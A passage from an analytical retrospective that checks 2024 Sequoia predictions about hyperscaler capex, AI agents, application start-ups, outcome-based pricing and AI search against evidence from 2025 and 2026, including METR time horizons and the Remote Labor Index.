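Spending was $165 billion higher than it would have been in a flat year. Under the test set out earlier, the claim would have been right if the total had stayed below about $276 billion, but the companies spent $140 billion more than that. The claim would have been partly right if spending had grown by more than 132% in 2024, but it grew by far less than that. Microsoft's spending growth slowed, but only to 56%. Google's growth sped up, although Cahn thought its spending was already levelling off.

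Cahn seems to have misjudged what finishing a data centre costs. He described 2024 as a year of signing deals and 2025 as a year of completing projects, but owners fill a data centre with chips as they complete it, and the chips cost far more than the land. His argument about rivalry could also have supported the opposite prediction, since companies that copy each other's restraint will also copy each other's spending. Two months earlier, Huang and Grady had written that infrastructure was "being driven by game theoretic behavior, not microeconomics", which turned out to be the better guide. Cahn was not alone in his mistake. In Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger*, the economist Joe Brusuelas said that the companies' spending plans had far exceeded expectations for 2025.

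### Why the totals differ

Published totals for 2025 capex vary. Axios cites a Bloomberg count of $359 billion for the same four companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* gives a total of nearly half a trillion dollars, but that total also includes Oracle.

Much of the disagreement comes from finance leases, under which a company takes equipment now and pays for it over the equipment's useful life. Microsoft obtained about $29 billion of infrastructure this way in 2025, so counting only cash payments leaves it out. Epoch AI found that the companies define capex differently. Microsoft includes new finance leases, Meta includes the repayments on them instead, and Google's parent, Alphabet, reports only cash. Amazon's total also includes almost $40 billion unrelated to its cloud business, much of it for warehouses and delivery.

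Other ways of measuring spending growth lead to much the same verdict. The market researcher Dell'Oro, which counts only data-centre spending and covers more companies, found growth of 57% in 2025, according to Lightwave's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated*. Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly spending from mid-2023 to the end of 2025 and found growth of 72% a year.

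Spending forecasts for 2026 also kept rising. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) reported that five companies were expected to spend more than $600 billion. By February 2026 the four largest alone were planning to spend about $650 billion, and by May up to $725 billion. Part of the increase pays for higher prices rather than more computing. Mark Zuckerberg said that most of the rise in Meta's forecast came from more expensive components, particularly memory.

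### What "problematic" returns could mean

Cahn was comparing what customers pay for AI with the investment made to serve them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $20 billion and Anthropic's was about $9 billion. Together that is about one-fourteenth of the four companies' capex. The comparison is too harsh, because data centres last for years and many also run search, advertising and ordinary cloud services.

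A fairer but still rough estimate counts three quarters of the capex as AI spending, the proportion IEEE ComSoc gives for 2026, and spreads it over five years. On those assumptions, the equipment bought in 2025 alone costs about $62 billion a year before electricity and staff, roughly twice the two labs' revenue. Microsoft and Google also have AI revenue, which narrows the gap, but the cost of equipment bought in earlier years widens it.

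"Problematic" could also refer to profits, in which case the answer depends on the company. Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to the reports Epoch AI used. Even without training costs, it would have lost about $1.1 billion. The large technology companies remained profitable, and Epoch AI found that their profits were still growing. Their profits are helped by accounting rules that spread the cost of a data centre over its working life.

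Epoch AI calculated that since mid-2023 the cash generated by the four companies and Oracle had grown about 23% a year, while their cash capex had grown about 70% a year. If those trends continued, capex would equal the cash generated around the third quarter of 2026, and the companies would then have to fund further increases from savings, borrowing or new shares. Amazon's capex nearly matched its operating cash flow in 2025, at $134.7 billion against $139.5 billion.

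Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. This growth improves the outlook for returns, but it came after the cutoff.

### Cahn's forecast for 2026

Cahn took the same view of returns in December 2025, putting AI revenue at tens of billions of dollars a year against investment of trillions over the following five years. He came closest to revisiting his capex forecast when he remarked that Microsoft and Amazon, whose capex had risen 56% and 61% respectively, had "pulled back slightly in 2025 relative to peers".

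He now predicted a "Year of Delays", in which suppliers would fail to keep up with strong demand because they had not expanded fast enough. His main example was TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips. Its revenue had risen 50% since 2022, but its capex had risen only 10%. He also expected shortages of generators, cooling units and skilled workers. The higher chip rents and memory prices of 2026 fit this account of scarce supply, but spending did not slow. Mantell and Stewart reported capex of $156.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter.

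### Verdicts on claims 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11

Claim 2, on cheaper and more plentiful tokens, is right, but it earns little credit because it continued an established trend.

Claim 3 is partly right. Sequoia correctly predicted in October 2024 that reasoning would become the main area of competition, and it did within months. But the labs' spending on training kept growing, so inference clouds grew alongside the giant training clusters instead of replacing them.

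Claim 9 is right in the sense Cahn intended, since revenue from AI customers stayed well short of the cost of the data centres.

Claim 10 is wrong. Capex grew more than six times as fast as the 10% limit allowed.

Claim 11 is right for 2025, on thinner evidence than the others.

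## Agents, applications and AI search

Falling token prices help anyone who builds on a foundation model, so they don't determine who will build the applications. Huang and Grady expected start-ups to build them because a general model can't account for how each firm works. They wrote that a scientist plans differently from a software engineer, and that engineers at different companies plan differently too. They thought it would be inefficient to encode all of this in one model. Instead, they expected application companies to build a "cognitive architecture", the code around a model that determines how it carries out a task.

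This code typically sends each request to whichever of several models suits it, and retrieves the customer's own records so the model needn't rely on its training. It also includes guardrails, which block actions the firm doesn't allow, and workflow code, which sets the order of the steps. When a shopper asks a retailer's Sierra agent for a refund, the agent has to find the order, apply that retailer's returns policy, and then either pay the refund or hand the shopper to a person. Sierra earns its fee only if the agent resolves the problem. Huang and Grady noted that Sierra was lucky to have the handoff as a harmless way to fail. They expected many other products to start as a "copilot", with a person checking the work, and become an "autopilot" later.

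They also expected models to absorb some of these techniques. That weakens their argument, because once a model absorbs a technique, the application company is no longer the only one that can offer it.

### Longer tasks, at even odds

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the "50% time horizon" from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The horizon is the task length, measured in that human time, at which the curve crosses 50%.

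Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 56 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, reached 4 hours 49 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated both on a larger set of tasks and got 60 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes. Either way, the horizon grew about fivefold in nine months, doubling every four months or slightly less. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of seven months since 2019.

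The exact figure for Opus 4.5 is uncertain, but the growth is too large to be noise. METR's estimate ranges from about 3 to 12 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more.

The horizon of nearly five hours describes the difficulty of tasks that Opus 4.5 fails half the time, not how long it can be left to work alone. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to METR's *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, and the best of its rivals managed 32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had been 15. So while the 50% horizon grew fivefold, the length of task that agents could do fairly reliably only about doubled.

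METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with full instructions and results that a computer can grade. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, warns that a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or contractor two hours, and that someone who already knew the project would be faster. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of grading it automatically.

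Progress continued in 2026. In January, Cotra guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called that guess much too conservative in March, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. In May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview probably reached at least 16 hours, and METR considered its measurements unreliable above that level. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities of public models were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

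### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on work that people had been paid to do. It used 240 projects, most from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each came with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

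For each project, three human evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each did so on 2.1%, GPT-5 on 1.7%, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent on 1.3%. Manus earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991.

About 36% of the submissions were incomplete, and 18% contained corrupted files. A common fault was a video far shorter than ordered, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The agents often couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a 3D model or playing a game. They did best on audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

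The index leaves out some of the work that suits agents best. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming because their evaluators couldn't easily assess it, and they excluded projects that require talking to the client, so the result is weak evidence about Cursor or Sierra. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

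Scores hardly moved before the end of 2025. GPT-5.2, released that December, also passed on 2.5% of projects. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The same analysis found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. METR's method depends on longer tasks being harder, which seems to hold for code but not for freelance work in general, so a five-hour horizon in software does not imply the same horizon in a field such as architecture.

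### Why coding came first

Code is easy to check automatically, as Huang and Grady had pointed out. Labs can therefore train agents on huge numbers of programming tasks without paying people to grade each attempt. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress might not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

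The same property helps the customer, because a programmer can test, read and undo an agent's change. An agent that fails half the time can therefore still save work. By contrast, a client who receives a bad floor plan may not find out until much later. Programmers also keep most of their work in text files, which language models handle well. At Sequoia's annual conference in May 2025, Huang said that coding had reached "screaming product-market fit", according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2025* (2025).

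### Few companies had deployed agents

Adoption of agents lagged well behind their capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function, but the share who had scaled up agents was in single digits in nearly every function. Even in IT and knowledge management, about two-thirds reported no use of agents at all. Technology companies were ahead, with 24% using agents at scale in software engineering and 21% in service operations, which includes customer support.

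These are managers' own reports, and people disagree about what counts as an agent. McKinsey also ran the survey in June and July, before the strongest agents of the year came out. Some companies surely started using agents later in 2025, but probably too few to change the overall result, since large firms take months to approve and connect new software. In April 2026 Grady was still advising founders to exploit the gap between what models could do and what the Fortune 500 had deployed, as Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) records. At the same event, Huang declared 2026 the year of agents.

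### The six companies

A few start-ups grew very fast even though adoption across the economy was slow. The table tracks the six companies Huang and Grady listed. Most figures come from the companies' own announcements, but Abridge's revenue comes from a report in The Information.

| Company | Product | Revenue or performance in 2025 | Last valuation announced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | Legal work | Annualised revenue above $100 million (August) | $8 billion |
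| Glean | Workplace assistant | Annualised revenue of $200 million (December), double the level early in the year | $7.2 billion |
| Factory | Coding agents | First place on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents at the command line (September) | $300 million |
| Abridge | Medical notes | About $117 million a year in signed contracts (early 2025) | $5.3 billion |
| XBOW | Security testing | First place in HackerOne's US ranking (June) | Not published |
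| Sierra | Customer service | Annualised revenue of $100 million (November) | $10 billion |

This is a strong list. Four of the six companies had annual sales of at least $100 million, and Sierra reached that level less than two years after its launch. The revenue is better evidence than the valuations, which depend on what investors such as Sequoia are willing to pay.

The best evidence of agents' ability comes from XBOW, whose system beat human competitors to the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward outsiders for reporting security flaws. This result supports Huang and Grady's claim that XBOW matched highly skilled human testers, although XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them. Security testing is also like coding in that results can often be checked, since a tester can prove that a flaw exists by exploiting it.

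Revenue doesn't measure how much of the work these products do alone. A lawyer who uses Harvey to draft a memo still has to check it, and a doctor still signs the note that Abridge writes.

### The labs did not stop at the API

In 2025 the labs competed in coding, the biggest market for AI applications. Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February and released it fully in May. Anthropic said the product's annualised revenue reached $1 billion in November. That is about twice the combined figures for Harvey, Glean, Abridge and Sierra in the table. OpenAI released its own coding agent, Codex, in the spring and said in October that daily use had grown tenfold since early August. Google paid $2.4 billion in July to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hire its key staff.

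The labs were plainly trying to sell applications beyond coding. OpenAI launched Operator, which uses a web browser, in January, and deep research, which compiles reports from the web, in February. It combined the two in ChatGPT agent in July. Anthropic introduced a version of Claude for financial services that month. ChatGPT agent scored 1.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which suggests that some of these products could do less than the labs promised.

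Huang and Grady missed that the labs already had the expertise to build coding tools. Their researchers write software all day, so they were the first users of their own tools. A lab can also train its model and its product together, and it pays what the model costs to run, while a start-up pays the retail price.

Cursor is the best evidence in Huang and Grady's favour. Its maker, Anysphere, had about $100 million in annualised revenue at the start of 2025 and more than $1 billion by November. It grew while competing with Anthropic's Claude Code and buying Anthropic's models, which shows that start-ups could build large businesses in a market that the labs had entered. But Anthropic was both one of its main suppliers and a main rival, an uncomfortable position that helps to explain why Cursor later trained its own model on top of Kimi.

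The labs left more room for other companies in law and medicine than in coding, but coding was a far larger market. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that companies spent $4 billion on AI coding tools in 2025, more than half of all their spending on AI built for particular departments. The claim that the labs "mostly" stopped at the API could be defended if every profession counts equally, regardless of spending.

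### Who charged for results

Payment by outcome took hold in customer service and barely spread beyond it. As Sierra grew, more companies bought support this way. Its competitor Intercom had charged 99 cents per resolved problem since 2023, and Zendesk adopted a similar scheme in 2024. Salesforce instead launched its agents in late 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether or not the problem was resolved. It added per-action pricing in May 2025 and later offered per-user licences.

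Most of the other companies on Huang and Grady's list did not adopt Sierra's outcome-based pricing. Harvey, Glean and Abridge mainly charged per user, as ordinary software companies do. Cursor and Claude Code sold monthly subscriptions with usage limits and charged heavy users more. This was a move away from a flat fee per seat, but customers paid for computing whether or not the agent succeeded.

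Reliability probably explains much of this. If an agent succeeds half the time and the seller is paid only for successes, each sale has to cover the cost of two attempts on average. The buyer and seller also need to agree on what counts as success. A support problem is either closed or it comes back, and a person can take over if the agent gets stuck. It is much harder to judge whether a legal memo succeeded, and a mistake in one could cost far more than the fee.

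### "Now it's possible"

Huang and Grady returned to the subject in January 2026 with *2026: This is AGI*, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "the ability to figure things out". They wrote that AGI in this sense had already arrived in the form of agents that can work on a problem for a long time, with coding agents as the first example.

They described the applications of 2023 and 2024 as "talkers" and those of 2026 and 2027 as "doers", which leaves 2025 in neither group. They dated the decisive improvement in coding agents to "the last few weeks". On pricing they wrote, "Remember all that talk of selling work? Now it's possible." Much of that talk had been their own. In October 2024 they had written in the present tense that AI companies "sell work", so by writing "now" they conceded that this hadn't been practical for most companies in 2025.

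Sequoia's second concession was about who builds the applications. It now called the cognitive architecture an "agent harness", and still described designing one as "the domain of the application layer". But its three examples of well-loved products with excellent harnesses were Manus, Factory's agents and Claude Code, which is made by Anthropic, an AI lab.

Huang and Grady's estimate that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes was sober, and close to METR's 80% horizon. Their claim that AGI had arrived is harder to reconcile with that estimate. Their examples were an agent that finds a job candidate in 31 minutes and Harvey's agents, which they said function as an associate at a law firm. They gave no measurements for either, and the Remote Labor Index had just found that agents failed at least 97% of ordinary freelance projects. Weeks earlier, their colleague Cahn had placed AGI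 in the 2030s. The two views are compatible only because Huang and Grady defined AGI so loosely, and they admitted that their definition would not settle any philosophical debates.

### Did AI search spread?

Cahn predicted that AI search would "proliferate" in 2025. A reasonable test is whether use roughly doubled at more than one service. If only one service grew that much, the prediction would be partly right, and if none did, it would be wrong.

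ChatGPT passes easily. OpenAI reported 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Not all of them were searching, but *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that requests for information rose from 14% of messages to 24% in the year to July 2025. Some of those answers came from the model's memory and not from the web, so this overstates search in the strict sense, but the growth is large enough that ChatGPT still passes.

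Perplexity's query volume also nearly doubled in seven months, from about 100 million a week in October 2024 to 780 million a month in May 2025, according to its chief executive. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, grew from more than 1 billion monthly users in October 2024 to 2 billion in July 2025. The AI Overviews figure deserves less weight because Google shows the summaries to people who didn't ask for them. Google's AI Mode, which people have to choose, had 75 million daily users by autumn 2025.

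Cahn imagined specialised search engines for each profession, and the clearest success was in medicine. OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, reported 8.5 million consultations a month in July and 15 million in October. Doctors have good reason to prefer it to a general chatbot because they want answers tied to published research and written for clinicians. Harvey gave lawyers something similar, although it does much more than search. It is much less clear whether the typical office worker now uses one AI search engine for work and another at home, as Cahn expected.

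Google's revenue from search and related advertising rose about 13%, from $198 billion in 2024 to roughly $225 billion in 2025, and growth sped up during the year. In May, an Apple executive testified that searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time, and Alphabet's shares dropped sharply. But Google gave its existing users AI answers faster than rivals could win those users over. Websites that depend on Google did worse. The Pew Research Center found that Americans clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of Google searches with an AI summary, compared with 15% of those without one. Cahn had called AI search a challenge to Google but never predicted that Google would lose, so Google's success doesn't count against him.

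### Verdicts on claims 4, 5, 6 and 8

Claim 4, that the labs would mostly leave applications to others, was wrong. The labs entered the largest application market within months and built one of its most successful products. Huang and Grady's separate claim that start-ups could still thrive was right.

Claim 5 is partly right. Agents improved very quickly at software, and systems of several agents began to spread. Anthropic's research tool, for instance, used a lead agent that divided a question among other agents. But Huang and Grady had predicted "sophisticated and robust" applications, and in 2025 agents' reliability improved much more slowly than their ability to finish an occasional long task.

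Claim 6 barely qualifies as partly right. Some companies sold finished work in customer service, priced by outcome, but most AI companies still charged by user or by usage.

Claim 8 is right. AI search spread at several services at once, including Google's own.
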